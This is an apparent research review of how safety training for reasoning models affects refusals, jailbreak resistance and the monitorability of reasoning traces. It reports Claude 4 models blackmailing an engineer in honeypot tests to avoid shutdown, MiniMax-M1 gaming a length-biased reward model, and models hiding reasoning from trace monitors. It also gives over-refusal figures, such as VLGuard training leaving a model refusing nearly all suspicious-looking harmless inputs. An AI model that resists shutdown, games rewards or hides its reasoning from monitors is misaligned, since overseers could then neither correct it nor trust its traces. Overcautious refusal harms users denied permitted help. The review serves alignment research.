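| None | 58.8 | 2.0 | 64.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1's ordinary traces | 40.8 | 1.9 | 64.0 |
| R1 traces, with a prompt to look for risks | 11.5 | 5.5 | 65.1 |
| R1 traces, with a prompt to refuse firmly as well | 5.7 | 7.5 | 62.7 |
| Short traces from GPT-4o | 6.8 | 6.9 | 63.7 |
| Checklist traces from GPT-4o | 4.2 | 9.4 | 64.1 |
| Empty block and a fixed refusal | 31.5 | 4.8 | 56.0 |

With 50 questions, each answer changes the score on a given attack by two percentage points, so the differences among the best three rows mean little. The finding that long, short and checklist traces work about equally well is more robust. The checklist marks each of eight categories, such as harassment and privacy, yes or no, and contains almost none of the weighing of reasons that "deliberation" suggests. Zhang and colleagues found that all three kinds of trace analyze the request, check it against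 policy and then plan a response. The longer traces also consider other possibilities, such as the user being merely curious, but these rarely change the verdict.

That fits the evidence that models often settle on a refusal early, but it complicates the case for teaching reasons. If a checklist teaches refusal as well as an argument does, the benefit may come from getting the model to classify the request before it responds, and the reasons may add little. But the tests involved only requests for harmful information, and a checklist might do much worse when two legitimate considerations conflict.

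Training on ordinary traces from DeepSeek-R1 worked surprisingly badly, even though a safety classifier had approved both the traces and the answers. Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the problem to what they call weak vacillation, in which the model firmly rejects the harmful part of a request but hesitates over a harmless part, such as whether to adopt the persona that the jailbreak asks for. Filtering raised the proportion of examples with this pattern from 0.33 to 0.66, because the classifier removed worse traces and left these.

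The explanation was tested on the 7-billion-parameter model with 250 examples per condition. Removing every risky pattern except weak vacillation didn't help, but removing weak vacillation as well cut the attack success rate from 45% to 21%. A model can evidently learn to be partly persuaded by harmful requests even from examples in which it never complies.

To fix this, they prompted R1 to refuse immediately in the trace, without considering other ways to fulfill the request. Training on these traces made the models safer, but it also selects against hesitation, which an overseer might want to see. We can't tell from an attack success rate whether the models hesitate less or only write about their hesitation less.

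The average in the row with the empty block combines very different results, though it seems to show that some reasoning is necessary, as Zhang and colleagues conclude. The 7-billion-parameter model was as easy to attack as before training, while Qwen3-14B had the lowest attack success rate of any version of that model, 1.3%. Qwen3-14B also lost more than half its programming score, and the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on one mathematics benchmark fell from 92% to 52%.

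The empty-block data not only lacked reasoning but also used the same sentence for every refusal, whereas the other datasets had varied answers. Models trained on it also got no practice at refusing after a full trace. A fairer control would keep the varied answers and remove only the traces.

When the 100 harmless requests were left out of training, attacks on the 7-billion-parameter model almost never succeeded, but it refused up to 54.7% of harmless requests, even when the refusals it was trained on included reasons. A model trained on reasons only for refusing has little from which to learn when it should comply.

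### Imitating reasons or earning a reward for them

Neither of those studies used RL, although deliberative alignment relies on it. Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) compared SFT and RL directly in *Beyond SFT*. Their SFT runs used three published datasets of safety reasoning, STAR-1, SafeChain and R2D-R1. Their RL runs used the STAR-1 prompts without the example responses, and a reward model scored what the model wrote. All versions involved reasoning, so the comparison shows how much the training method matters but not what training on reasons adds.

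SFT results varied widely by dataset and model. On AttaQ, a benchmark of harmful questions scored from 0 to 1 (higher is safer), training on the STAR-1 dataset raised the score from 0.37 to 0.76 for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, while training on SafeChain left that model's score unchanged. SafeChain lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 0.73 to 0.49, and STAR-1 raised the score of IBM's Granite-4.0-Tiny-Preview by only 0.02. Jia and colleagues suggest that STAR-1 suits the distilled model because the dataset's traces also came from DeepSeek-R1. In their tests, the distilled model assigned those traces higher probability than Granite did, which is consistent with that explanation but doesn't prove it.

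RL on the STAR-1 prompts scored slightly higher on safety than imitating the STAR-1 traces, by 0.02 to 0.03 on AttaQ and by 0.07 on AIR-Bench, a benchmark based on regulations and company policies. RL also preserved general ability somewhat better in the distilled model, which originally scored 49.2% on graduate-level science questions, compared with 47.5% after SFT and 49.7% after RL. Qwen3-8B, however, scored higher on the same questions after SFT than after RL. The largest loss of general ability came from imitating R2D-R1, which lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2024 mathematics problems from 74% to 60%.

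Jia and colleagues did not test jailbreaks, so their results are weaker evidence about new situations than those of the two earlier comparisons. AttaQ and AIR-Bench were not in the training data, but they consist largely of openly harmful requests. *STAIR*, which trains a model to prefer safer reasoning at each step rather than only safer whole responses, offers some evidence on harder prompts. It reports that a Llama model scored 0.88 on StrongREJECT, a jailbreak benchmark, 0.15 above the best alternative.

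Unlike OpenAI's grader, the reward model in *Beyond SFT* read the trace together with the answer, so this was process supervision, though with less incentive to hide anything than in the reward-hacking experiments. Jia and colleagues did look at one feature of the reasoning, the uncertainty around words such as "wait" and "but" that often mark a change of direction. They measured it by entropy,

H = − Σⱼ pⱼ · log₂ pⱼ

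where pⱼ is the probability of each possible next token. Entropy is 0 bits when the model is certain and 1 bit when two tokens are equally likely. On harmful requests it averaged 0.24 bits before training, 0.12 after SFT and 0.09 after RL. With just two possible tokens, 0.24 bits would mean odds of about 96 to 4, and 0.09 bits about 99 to 1. On mathematics problems RL changed it much less, from 3.12 to 3.00.

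Jia and colleagues interpret their entropy measurements as evidence that RL suppresses unsafe exploration while leaving useful exploration alone. The measurements could also mean that the reasoning has become more performative, and a test that alters the trace could help settle whether it has. They also made all the models follow the original model's text when measuring entropy, so the figures don't show what the trained models would have written on their own.

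### Reasons in the answer instead of the trace

The strongest evidence for teaching reasons comes from a study whose training data contained no reasoning traces. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic responded after finding that its Claude 4 models sometimes took drastic steps when acting as autonomous agents in fictional scenarios, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The main tests were honeypots, scenarios that give the model a tempting chance to misbehave, such as by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs on average.

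Kutasov and colleagues first trained the model on scenarios much like the tests. They generated about 10,000 transcripts (roughly 30 million tokens) and kept only those in which the model didn't misbehave. This training lowered the misbehavior rate only to 15%.

They then generated new responses with an instruction added to the prompt, for example to think carefully about the role of AI agents, to be transparent, and to object openly to unjust rules while leaving the final decision to humans. They removed the instruction before training, as in deliberative alignment, and again kept only examples of good conduct. The new responses tended to discuss the model's values and obligations, whereas earlier ones had often ignored the chance to misbehave. Training on the best version lowered the rate to about 3%, and to about 1% with about 85 million tokens. Results were similar when each dataset had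 exactly 8,000 transcripts, so the amount of data doesn't explain the gap between 15% and 3%.

Training on three million tokens of advice conversations also lowered the misbehavior rate to about 1%, with roughly one twenty-eighth as much data as the largest set of test-like scenarios. In these conversations, a user faces an ethical dilemma, often one where they could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and Claude gives thoughtful advice. Claude doesn't face the dilemma itself or take any actions.

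| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehavior in the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | None | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, good conduct | About 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, good conduct with reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
| Test-like scenarios, good conduct with reasons | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | About 3 million | About 1% |

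Training on the advice gives better evidence of generalization than training on the test-like scenarios, because the advice has so little in common with the honeypots. The model trained on it also had the best overall misbehavior score on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of conduct. Training on test-like scenarios can improve the test result without fixing the broader problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

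In this study, "reasons" means the explanation that a user can read. Kutasov and colleagues turned off extended thinking, Claude's reasoning block, in all the datasets behind these comparisons. The model was therefore trained to imitate the reasons in the answers, and the loss included no reasoning traces.

### What made the advice effective

Claude drafted each piece of advice, then rewrote it with the relevant part of its constitution in view. The constitution is a document in which Anthropic describes the character and values it wants Claude to have. Without the rewriting step, training reduced the misbehavior rate only from 22% to 19%. The unrewritten drafts were also advice about ethical dilemmas, and the model had been encouraged to follow the constitution when writing them, so developers can't count on training data to work just because it discusses ethics.

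This result also makes it harder to attribute the effect to the reasons themselves. Rewriting may have improved the explanations, the advice itself, or both. The instruction that produced the 3% result was to be transparent and defer to humans, so it could have changed the model's actions as well as its explanations. The filter only guaranteed that the model didn't misbehave. Deleting the explanations from the good transcripts and training on the rest would show how much the explanations contributed.

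Other experiments in the study suggest that showing the model what kind of character it is supposed to have has a broader effect. Training on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about admirable AI systems lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in another set-up. The stories describe a character's motives and inner life, so they teach reasons in another format. In smaller Claude models, the improvement from this kind of training persisted through subsequent RL.

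More varied training data helped even without new reasons. When Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of unused tools and more varied instructions to ordinary RL conversations about harmful requests, performance on the honeypots improved faster, although the users' messages stayed the same. They attribute the original problem largely to gaps in Claude 4's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. If they are right, training on reasons is one way to make safe behavior carry over to situations the training examples don't cover.

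The researchers don't claim that these methods would stop a model from learning to hack its rewards in environments that encourage it, and they don't fully understand why the methods work. They also experimented only on Claude models. The advice data results need to be replicated on other models before other developers can assume that three million tokens would have as large an effect on theirs.

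### Separating reasons from reasoning blocks

If explanations in the answer carry safe behavior over to new situations, as the Anthropic result suggests, developers may be able to teach reasons without supervising the reasoning trace. However, Kutasov and colleagues did not compare this approach with training on advice that puts the same explanation in the trace and only a recommendation in the answer, which might work better, worse or equally well.

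Putting reasons in the trace may also differ less from putting them in an explanation than it seems. When an agent writes an explanation before acting, the explanation can influence the action just as a trace can. Training on explanations might work by giving the model practice at thinking before it acts, even with the reasoning block turned off. Training on answers alone can also change the trace.

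The evidence for training on the reasoning block itself is narrower. Wang and colleagues showed large gains on disguised requests when models were trained to reason before refusing, but those models weren't reasoning models to begin with. Zhang and colleagues used reasoning models and showed that the choice of trace makes a very large difference, but their version without traces also used different refusals, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the traces. Both teams studied whether a model gives out harmful information. The honeypots tested how an agent acts when nobody has asked for anything harmful, which is closer to the behavior monitors are meant to catch, but the training in that case put the reasons in the answer rather than in the reasoning block.

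None of these comparisons measured monitorability, meaning how well a monitor could predict misbehavior from the traces, before and after training. Wang, Zhang, Jia and Kutasov and their colleagues reported misbehavior, and most also reported general ability or needless refusals. OpenAI's announcement of deliberative alignment mentions monitoring traces for deception as a separate area of research but gives no results.

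A lower misbehavior rate doesn't show how well a monitor can catch the remaining misbehavior from the traces, and it makes this harder to measure. At a rate of 22%, 1,000 runs contain about 220 cases for testing the monitor. At 1%, they contain about 10, and if the monitor misses three, researchers can't tell whether the traces have become less revealing or the remaining cases were unusual. They would need many more runs, or tasks that make misbehavior more common.

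A monitor might also misjudge good reasoning that hides nothing. Kutasov and colleagues quote a blackmail scenario in which, in the original kind of response, the model argues that threatening an engineer serves its goal. After training on the advice data, the model considers blackmail as the first of five options, describes the leverage it has, and rejects the idea as a betrayal of its principles. A monitor that looks for talk of blackmail would flag both responses. It can judge them correctly only if it follows each argument to its conclusion and the model acts on that conclusion.

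## What do empty reasoning blocks teach a model?

Many datasets for customizing models, like Anthropic's advice data, contain no reasoning traces, so a developer who trains a reasoning model on them has to decide what to do about the missing traces. Having another model write them costs money and brings in that model's habits. It is cheaper to leave the reasoning block empty or omit it.

Including empty reasoning blocks in the loss has a strong effect because the block is the same in every example. The closing tag always follows the opening tag, so f in the slope p − f is 1, and training keeps raising the probability that the model closes the block immediately toward 1. The closing tag's effects on the model add up across examples, while those of answer tokens partly cancel because the tokens vary. The data doesn't indicate when to skip reasoning, so the model could learn to skip it on one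 subject or on everything.

### Sorting traces into four kinds

In May 2026, Twist and colleagues fine-tuned four open reasoning models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 2,674 chemistry questions. Each training response contained an explanation followed by a final answer, but no reasoning trace. During training, they repeatedly tested the models on 256 new chemistry questions, 256 grade-school mathematics problems and 256 programming problems.

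They counted a trace as valid if it was complete, contained some text and could be separated from the answer. Otherwise, they classed it as empty, missing (no trace at all) or truncated (begun but never properly closed). They call the loss of valid traces during fine-tuning "reasoning-trace collapse".

Accuracy alone can't reveal a collapse. If v is the share of responses with a valid trace, a is the accuracy of those responses and b is the accuracy of the rest, then

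accuracy = v · a + (1 − v) · b

Here is an invented model that answers 100 questions before and after fine-tuning:

| | Valid traces | Correct with a valid trace | Other responses | Correct without one | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 90 | 81 | 10 | 5 | 86% |
| After | 10 | 9 | 90 | 77 | 86% |

Overall accuracy and the 90% accuracy of responses with a valid trace are both unchanged. But a monitor that reads traces now has reasoning to read in 10 cases instead of 90.

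### What happened on the chemistry questions

The real results were equally stark for some models. Each cell gives the percentage of chemistry responses with a valid trace, then the percentage of correct answers in parentheses. The two masked columns differ in whether the question also counted toward the loss.

| Model | Before | Empty block in the loss | No block | Block masked | Block and question masked | Teacher's traces |
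|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 73 (29) | 0 (54) | 0 (52) | 81 (43) | 83 (45) | 99 (51) |
| Nemotron-7B | 73 (34) | 0 (51) | 0 (54) | 75 (44) | 82 (50) | 98 (45) |
| Llama-R1-8B | 57 (32) | 71 (43) | 0 (55) | 62 (42) | 54 (39) | 98 (55) |
| Olmo-3-7B | 84 (24) | 62 (23) | 59 (20) | 62 (21) | 71 (32) | 24 (11) |

When trained with either low-effort format, Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B stopped writing valid reasoning traces for chemistry problems, while their accuracy rose by 17 to 25 percentage points. With empty blocks, only about 10% of Qwen3-8B's traces were valid after 400 of the 2,000 training steps, and none were valid by step 700. A lower learning rate slowed this decline, but the model also learned less chemistry.

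Part of the gain in accuracy comes from avoiding truncation. Before fine-tuning, 27% of these two models' chemistry responses were cut off before reaching an answer, and a model that skips the trace can't get stuck in it. The models had also learned to put an explanation in the answer, so some of the reasoning may have moved there. These explanations are less useful to a monitor than traces, because the training directly shaped them, and Korbak and colleagues valued traces for being free of that kind of pressure.

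The choice between an empty block and no block made a large difference, but neither was safer for all three models. On the mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B wrote valid traces 60% of the time after training with empty blocks and 96% after training with no blocks. The result was reversed for Llama-R1-8B (100% after empty blocks and 59% after no blocks) and Olmo-3-7B (80% and 45%). For each model, the worse format was the default in its own template.

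The mathematics results also show that some answers depend little on a trace. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 95% to 80% after training with empty blocks, but most of the loss came from traces that the model began and didn't finish. The 60.2% of responses with valid traces were right 98.4% of the time, which accounts for about 59 of the 80 points. Another 18.2% of responses were truncated and evidently earned no credit. The remaining 20 or so points must therefore come from the 21.7% of responses with an empty block, about 93% of which were correct. The model may have skipped its reasoning mainly on easier problems, but someone checking only the answers would hardly have noticed that it was skipping.

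### Where the collapse spreads

The models stopped writing traces mostly in the subject they were trained on. On programming problems, the chemistry-trained models still wrote valid traces at least 88% of the time, except for Llama-R1-8B trained without blocks (69%). Twist and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on mathematics and on code, with one run each. Training on mathematics with empty blocks eliminated traces on mathematics and chemistry but left many on programming. Training on code reduced traces most on programming. A larger model, Qwen3-14B, lost its chemistry traces as the smaller ones had.

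None of this was safety data. If safety data has the same effect, training on refusals with empty reasoning blocks would suppress traces most on harmful requests, where an overseer most wants to read them. A developer who checked for traces only on mathematics problems could miss the loss.

The study also measured whether traces were present, not whether they were honest, so a trace counts as valid even if the model had already settled on its answer or left out the real reason for it. GPT-5-mini checked 100 of Qwen3-8B's valid mathematics traces from before the chemistry training and judged 94% correct, compared with 92% of 100 from after it. So the surviving traces hadn't become noticeably worse.

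### Masking and its limits

Masking the empty block removes the closing tag from the loss. This worked well for Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B, which both ended with more valid chemistry traces than they started with and produced nearly all valid traces in mathematics. They scored lower on chemistry than most of the versions that had stopped reasoning, but truncated traces again explain much of the gap. When Qwen3-8B finished its trace, it answered correctly 53% to 54% of the time, about as often as the version that skipped reasoning altogether.

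For the other two models, masking did not clearly improve on leaving the empty block in the loss. Llama-R1-8B wrote fewer valid chemistry traces with the mask than without it. Olmo-3-7B did slightly better on chemistry with one of the two masks, but wrote fewer valid mathematics traces with either (69% and 53%, compared with 80% without a mask). The argument about the closing tag implies the opposite. Differences between the models' templates may partly explain this, since they affect which tokens a model has to produce itself, but nobody has tested this. Developers therefore can't assume that a mask will protect a particular model's traces.

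The other remedy was to have a teacher model, GPT-5-mini, fill the blocks. It received each question with its correct answer and wrote a concise summary of the steps between them, producing a usable trace for 90% of the examples. After training on these traces, three of the four models wrote valid traces almost every time. Olmo-3-7B got much worse, and its accuracy on mathematics fell from 96% to 21%. For unknown reasons, it usually ended its response before closing the block, although it was far from its length limit.

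The near-perfect rates for the other models don't mean their original reasoning survived. The teacher had the answer before it wrote anything, so every trace it supplied was an after-the-fact justification, and the students learned to write in that form. A monitor would find text in nearly every block, but there is no particular reason to think it would show how the student reached its answer.

Developers fill in missing traces in safety data the same way. *PsychoSafe* (2026) describes a dataset of 7,019 training examples meant to teach a model to refuse in a psychologically informed way. The refusals had no traces, so GPT-OSS-120B was used to generate one for each example from both the request and the finished response. Qwen 3.5 27B was then trained on the traces and responses together.

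### Taking the reasoning out of refusals

Fine-tuning on ordinary data can weaken a model's refusals as well as its reasoning traces. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models on harmless data to produce 138 versions, with thinking turned off in the Qwen3 models (*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*). In 84 of the versions, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. Qwen3-8B's compliance rose from 3% to between 23% and 34% after brief training on general instructions or code, while training on mathematics or medical questions left its refusals nearly unchanged.

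In every version, a probe fitted before the fine-tuning could still distinguish harmful from harmless requests almost without error, using the model's activations at the end of the request. An overseer without the traces could therefore use a probe to flag harmful requests, but it would not show how the model will respond to them.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) come closest to directly testing empty reasoning in safety data, in *THINKSAFE*. They have a model write its own safety data by telling it that a request is harmful and that it should refuse, and it writes a reasoning trace and a refusal. They then remove the instruction, discard any response that a safety classifier rejects, and fine-tune the model on the rest, along with its ordinary responses to harmless requests.

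To find out what the traces contribute, the researchers trained a second version of each model on the same data after deleting the traces from the refusals but not from the responses to harmless requests. Unlike the earlier comparisons of refusals with and without reasons, this one leaves the refusals themselves unchanged. The table gives an average of four failure rates (lower is better): harmful responses on three benchmarks and refusals of harmless requests on a fourth.

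| Model | Before training | Refusals with traces | Refusals without traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 48.2% | 29.6% | 27.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 7B | 43.7% | 29.5% | 44.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 8B | 39.1% | 19.1% | 33.7% |

Deleting the traces removed the whole benefit of the training for the 7-billion-parameter model and almost three quarters of it for the 8-billion-parameter model. Lee and colleagues write that removing traces consistently made the Qwen3 models less safe, but in their own results the smallest, Qwen3-0.6B, did slightly better without them. The average combines harmful answers with needless refusals, so it doesn't show which of the two improved.

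The average score on mathematics and science questions also fell, from 44.0% to 42.0% for Qwen3-0.6B, from 67.6% to 64.1% for the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and from 77.2% to 57.8% for Qwen3-4B, which also gave more harmful responses. The drop for Qwen3-4B is surprising because the harmless examples kept their full traces. Lee and colleagues suspect that training a model to reason on some requests and skip it on others makes its reasoning less stable, but they haven't isolated the cause. If they are right, empty reasoning on harmful requests can lower performance well outside the subject of the training data, unlike most of the collapses in the chemistry study. Counting valid traces on the mathematics problems would be an easy way to check whether the model still reasons there.

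A model trained on this data also has to classify a request as harmful or harmless before it writes anything, because the classification determines whether it writes a trace. This is easy when the request is obviously harmful, but recognizing a disguised one may require the reasoning that the training has taught the model to leave out.

Filling every block with the same text has a related problem, because identical text can't help a model tell one request from another. DirectRefusal, an earlier method that Lee and colleagues used for comparison, puts one fixed trace before every refusal. It raised the share of harmless requests refused from 5% to 84% for Qwen3-0.6B and from 0.4% to 38% for Qwen3-8B. Its training data differed in other ways, so the fixed trace may not be the only cause.

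### Two modes in one model

Some developers train on empty blocks deliberately. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a stage called Thinking Mode Fusion, in which a reasoning model was fine-tuned on a mix of thinking and non-thinking examples. The thinking examples contained traces the model itself had written, and the non-thinking examples had a flag in the prompt and an empty block in the response. Afterwards, a user could turn reasoning off with the flag, and a developer could do so by inserting an empty block before the model began to write. According to *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026), only the largest Qwen3 models went through this stage, and the smaller ones learned both modes from them.

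The flag lets the model learn both habits and keep them separate, because f for an immediate closing tag is 1 after the flag and 0 without it. The chemistry data had empty blocks but no flag, which may help explain why the habit of leaving the block empty spread to mathematics in Qwen3-8B but not in Nemotron-7B. Qwen3-8B already had a non-thinking mode, and fine-tuning without the flag may have made that mode the default.

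Researchers can also compare the safety of the two modes within one model, and the thinking mode is often less safe. Jia and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B's safety score on questions about deception was 0.90 with thinking off and 0.71 with thinking on. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) tested three Qwen3 models on 2,000 harmful requests. Turning thinking on raised the share of harmful answers from 35.4% to 41.4% for the 8B model, from 32.3% to 35.6% for the 14B model and from 30.9% to 41.5% for the 32B model.

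Other tests complicate this. *SafeRBench* (2025) found that thinking made the smallest and largest Qwen3 models riskier but the mid-sized ones safer. The result for the smallest, Qwen3-0.6B, is consistent with Lee and colleagues' finding that it improved slightly when they removed the traces from its refusals. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared fast and slow thinking in ten models and found that slow thinking tended to make them less safe on plain requests. However, OpenAI's gpt-oss models resisted attacks on their reasoning better when they thought for longer. On one benchmark, these attacks succeeded against gpt-oss-120b 35.2% of the time with fast thinking and never with slow thinking.

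OpenAI taught the gpt-oss models to reason about safety policies, so the gap may depend more on what a model has learned to do in its traces than on whether it writes any. Comparing the two modes can't settle this because they were trained on different examples, which could make one safer than the other even if reasoning itself had no effect.

*One Model, Two Modes* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found a larger gap in three recent models that handle images and text. On a set of hard harmful inputs, attacks succeeded 14.3 to 21.8 percentage points more often with thinking on than with it off. The modes disagreed more often than that difference shows, because non-thinking was sometimes the unsafe one. On 25% to 31% of the inputs, only one mode responded safely, and thinking was the unsafe mode about four to six times as often as non-thinking.

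The paper's remedy, DuoAlign, trains both modes together by RL. The model answers each input several times in each mode, and when the non-thinking answers earn a higher average reward, DuoAlign judges the thinking answers against that average. The gap shrank to between 2.8 and 3.8 points. For the smallest Qwen model, the share of hard harmful inputs on which both modes were safe rose from 40.5% to 67.6%, but the share of harmless but suspicious-looking inputs that both modes answered fell from 86.5% to 81.6%.

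DuoAlign narrows the gap partly by grading traces. A safe answer gets a reward of 0.6, but if the trace before it contains harmful content, the trace's tokens get −0.4. This is process supervision, though it gives the model less incentive to obfuscate than the reward-hacking experiments did. Neither the content score nor the length of the traces can show whether the model reasons more safely or has only stopped writing down the harmful parts.

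### From empty blocks to full reasoning

Even when a mask preserves a model's reasoning traces, every refusal in its fine-tuning data follows an empty block. In use, the model writes a trace before it answers, so the important measure is how often it refuses after its own traces.

Suppose that after training, a model refuses 99% of harmful requests when its reasoning block is empty. In use, the model writes reasoning traces, and 80% of them argue for refusing. It refuses after 99% of those traces, but after 10% of the other 20%, which argue for helping. Its overall refusal rate is then 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.10, or about 81%, while the rate would be 99% in a test with empty blocks. The training may improve the other figures too, but the loss doesn't measure them.

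How much this matters depends on how often the trace changes the decision. In tests by Ri and colleagues, it did so on 3% to 30% of prompts. For many requests, a lesson learned after an empty block might therefore carry over to responses with reasoning because the trace makes little difference, but it wouldn't carry over on the requests where the trace matters most.

The chemistry study contains some indirect evidence that what a model learns from empty reasoning blocks carries over to responses with full traces. The masked versions trained only on empty blocks, but most of them usually wrote full traces in the tests. Accuracy among responses with a valid trace rose by about 15 percentage points in all four models when only the answers counted toward the loss, and by 5 to 13 points when the questions counted too. The set of responses with valid traces changed after training, so part of the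 rise could be a selection effect. The result also may not extend to refusals, because a model can use new chemistry knowledge wherever its reasoning leads, but it can reason its way out of refusing.

*One Model, Two Modes* includes a less encouraging safety example among its comparison methods: VLGuard, a set of safety examples for models that answer directly. After training on it, the smallest Qwen model was safe in both modes on 91.7% of the hard harmful inputs, so the effect clearly reached the thinking mode. But the share of harmless inputs that both modes answered fell from 86.5% to 3.7%. In at least one mode, the model had learned to refuse nearly everything that looked suspicious, which carries over more easily than the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

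In all these cases the model had no motive to behave differently once it could reason. A 2026 study of supervised fine-tuning for models with opaque reasoning left open whether the effects of training would last after the shift to full reasoning if the model were motivated to exploit that shift.

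## What do released models show?

Experiments on reasoning traces usually try to change one treatment at a time, but a released model goes through several training stages that may each treat the trace differently. Its developer may disclose only some of those stages.

### What developers of open-weight models disclose

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, often come with a fairly detailed account of their training. DeepSeek described four stages for DeepSeek-R1, each of which put some pressure on the trace. The company first fine-tuned the model on long traces from an earlier model, R1-Zero, that had been filtered and processed for readability. It then used RL on reasoning problems, rewarding correct answers and traces that stayed in one language. Next, it collected new traces, discarded those with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code, and fine-tuned on the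 rest. The last stage was RL on both reasoning problems and general requests, in which the reward model for helpfulness scored only the answer, while the one for harmlessness scored the trace as well.

R1's harmlessness reward scores the reasoning trace, which makes it process supervision on safety data. A model usually gains little by hiding its reasons on such data, but the reward could still discourage it from writing down hazardous details or from considering a harmful request before refusing it. Outsiders can't measure this effect directly because DeepSeek didn't release an otherwise identical model whose harmlessness reward didn't score the trace.

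In Anthropic's 2025 experiments with hints, R1 mentioned more of the hints it used than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did overall, but fewer of the troubling ones. This is weak evidence that a harmlessness grader taught R1 not to write about wrongdoing, because many other differences between the two companies' models could also produce that pattern.

The Qwen team started Qwen3's reasoning training on filtered traces, having removed those that showed guesswork, contradicted the final answer or made no sense. This filtering is sensible for teaching mathematics, but it may make the model's traces less informative. A model trained on the remaining traces has seen few examples of admitting to a guess, but it may still guess. Removing contradictions also teaches the model to write traces that agree with its answers, whether or not the traces produced those answers. Qwen3's final stage was RL on about 20 kinds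 of task, including instruction following and human preferences. The team did not specify whether the preference reward depended on the traces.

MiniMax started RL for MiniMax-M1 on problems with checkable answers, then gradually mixed in general tasks scored by reward models. It trained the reasoning traces against those reward models as well. The reward models were biased toward longer outputs, and MiniMax-M1 learned to exploit this by writing more. MiniMax monitored for this during training and recalibrated the reward model when it happened. MiniMax could detect the exploitation because length is easy to measure. It would have been much harder to detect if the reward models had given higher scores to traces that merely sounded conscientious.

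NVIDIA did not make clear whether the reward model in the last stage of Llama Nemotron's training saw the traces. Zhipu AI trained three expert versions of GLM-4.5, for reasoning, general chat and agent tasks, and then distilled them into one model, but it did not make clear how it treated each version's traces. GLM-4.5's traces may therefore reveal more on mathematics problems than in agent work, where overseers need them most, or the reverse. Moonshot AI penalized length so heavily in Kimi K2's training that the model reasons for a paragraph at most, which leaves a monitor little to read. The length penalty also counts as process supervision under the broad definition of Korbak and colleagues.

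### Accidental grading at OpenAI

OpenAI and Anthropic publish less about their training methods, but both have disclosed mistakes that let graders see traces.

OpenAI aims to avoid strong training pressure on traces, and has said it will report monitorability in its system cards (the safety reports that accompany new models). When Korbak, Carroll and Baker presented the CoT-Control benchmark, they restated the company's commitment and named GPT-5.4 Thinking as the first model whose system card would also report controllability. OpenAI has since disclosed that graders had read some of that model's traces during RL, along with traces from several smaller or "Instant" models. The graders were language models that scored transcripts, and their scores fed into the reward. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts. OpenAI found the problem by building a system that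 automatically detects trace grading and running it over past training runs.

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling AI systems that may be misaligned, criticized a draft of OpenAI's findings, and OpenAI added some of the missing information. Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* goes through the evidence.

OpenAI checked whether giving the grader the trace had changed its scores. A grader given the trace agreed with one not given it about as often as two graders without the trace agreed with each other when their prompts differed slightly. OpenAI also ran Guan and colleagues' test suite on versions of the models from the affected stages of training, and the monitorability score stayed fairly constant. It reran the training for GPT-5.4 Instant, but not for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and again saw no effect on the score.

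In separate experiments, OpenAI deliberately put pressure on reasoning traces during RL and checked whether several properties changed, such as how confident the traces sounded. The amounts of RL it tried weren't enough to change them. All but one of these experiments put pressure on more samples than were accidentally affected in any released model.

OpenAI concluded that the grading was unlikely to have had substantial effects. Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed and estimated that the investigation removed 80% of the extra worry that news of the grading would otherwise have caused.

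### How much pressure is in 1.5%?

The remaining worry is that some effects were too weak or too rare for these tests to detect. Two graders with slightly different prompts might disagree on 3% of attempts even without the trace. If seeing the trace changed another 1% of verdicts, OpenAI's comparison could easily have missed it. The trace would then have affected the reward in 1% of 1.5% of attempts, or 1.5 in every 10,000.

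That sounds negligible, but small pressures can add up in RL. Suppose the reward is R + c(z), where c(z) is the small part that depends on what the grader thinks of the trace z. The simplest RL update is proportional to the reward, so on average it splits into a part due to R and a part due to c(z). If c(z) varies a ten-thousandth as much as the whole reward, its push on the trace is a ten-thousandth as strong. But that push keeps favoring the same kinds of trace, while random variation in the rest of the reward tends to average out. Redwood therefore estimates that

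N_eff ≈ r · N

where N is the number of attempts, r is the standard deviation of c(z) divided by that of the whole reward, and N_eff is the number of attempts that would have the same effect if the trace decided everything. With r at one ten-thousandth, ten million attempts would count as 1,000. This holds for simple RL with small updates, and Redwood knows of no strong evidence against it in practice.

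OpenAI doesn't publish the scale of its RL. Redwood guesses that the run might have used ten trillion tokens, in which case 1.5 in 10,000 would be 1.5 billion tokens. That is plausibly more RL than in almost any published experiment on how quickly training damages monitorability, and the model is more capable. OpenAI's own pressure experiments partly address this concern, but only for the properties they measured. A model might learn to stop mentioning something rare much sooner, or much later, than it learns to sound more confident.

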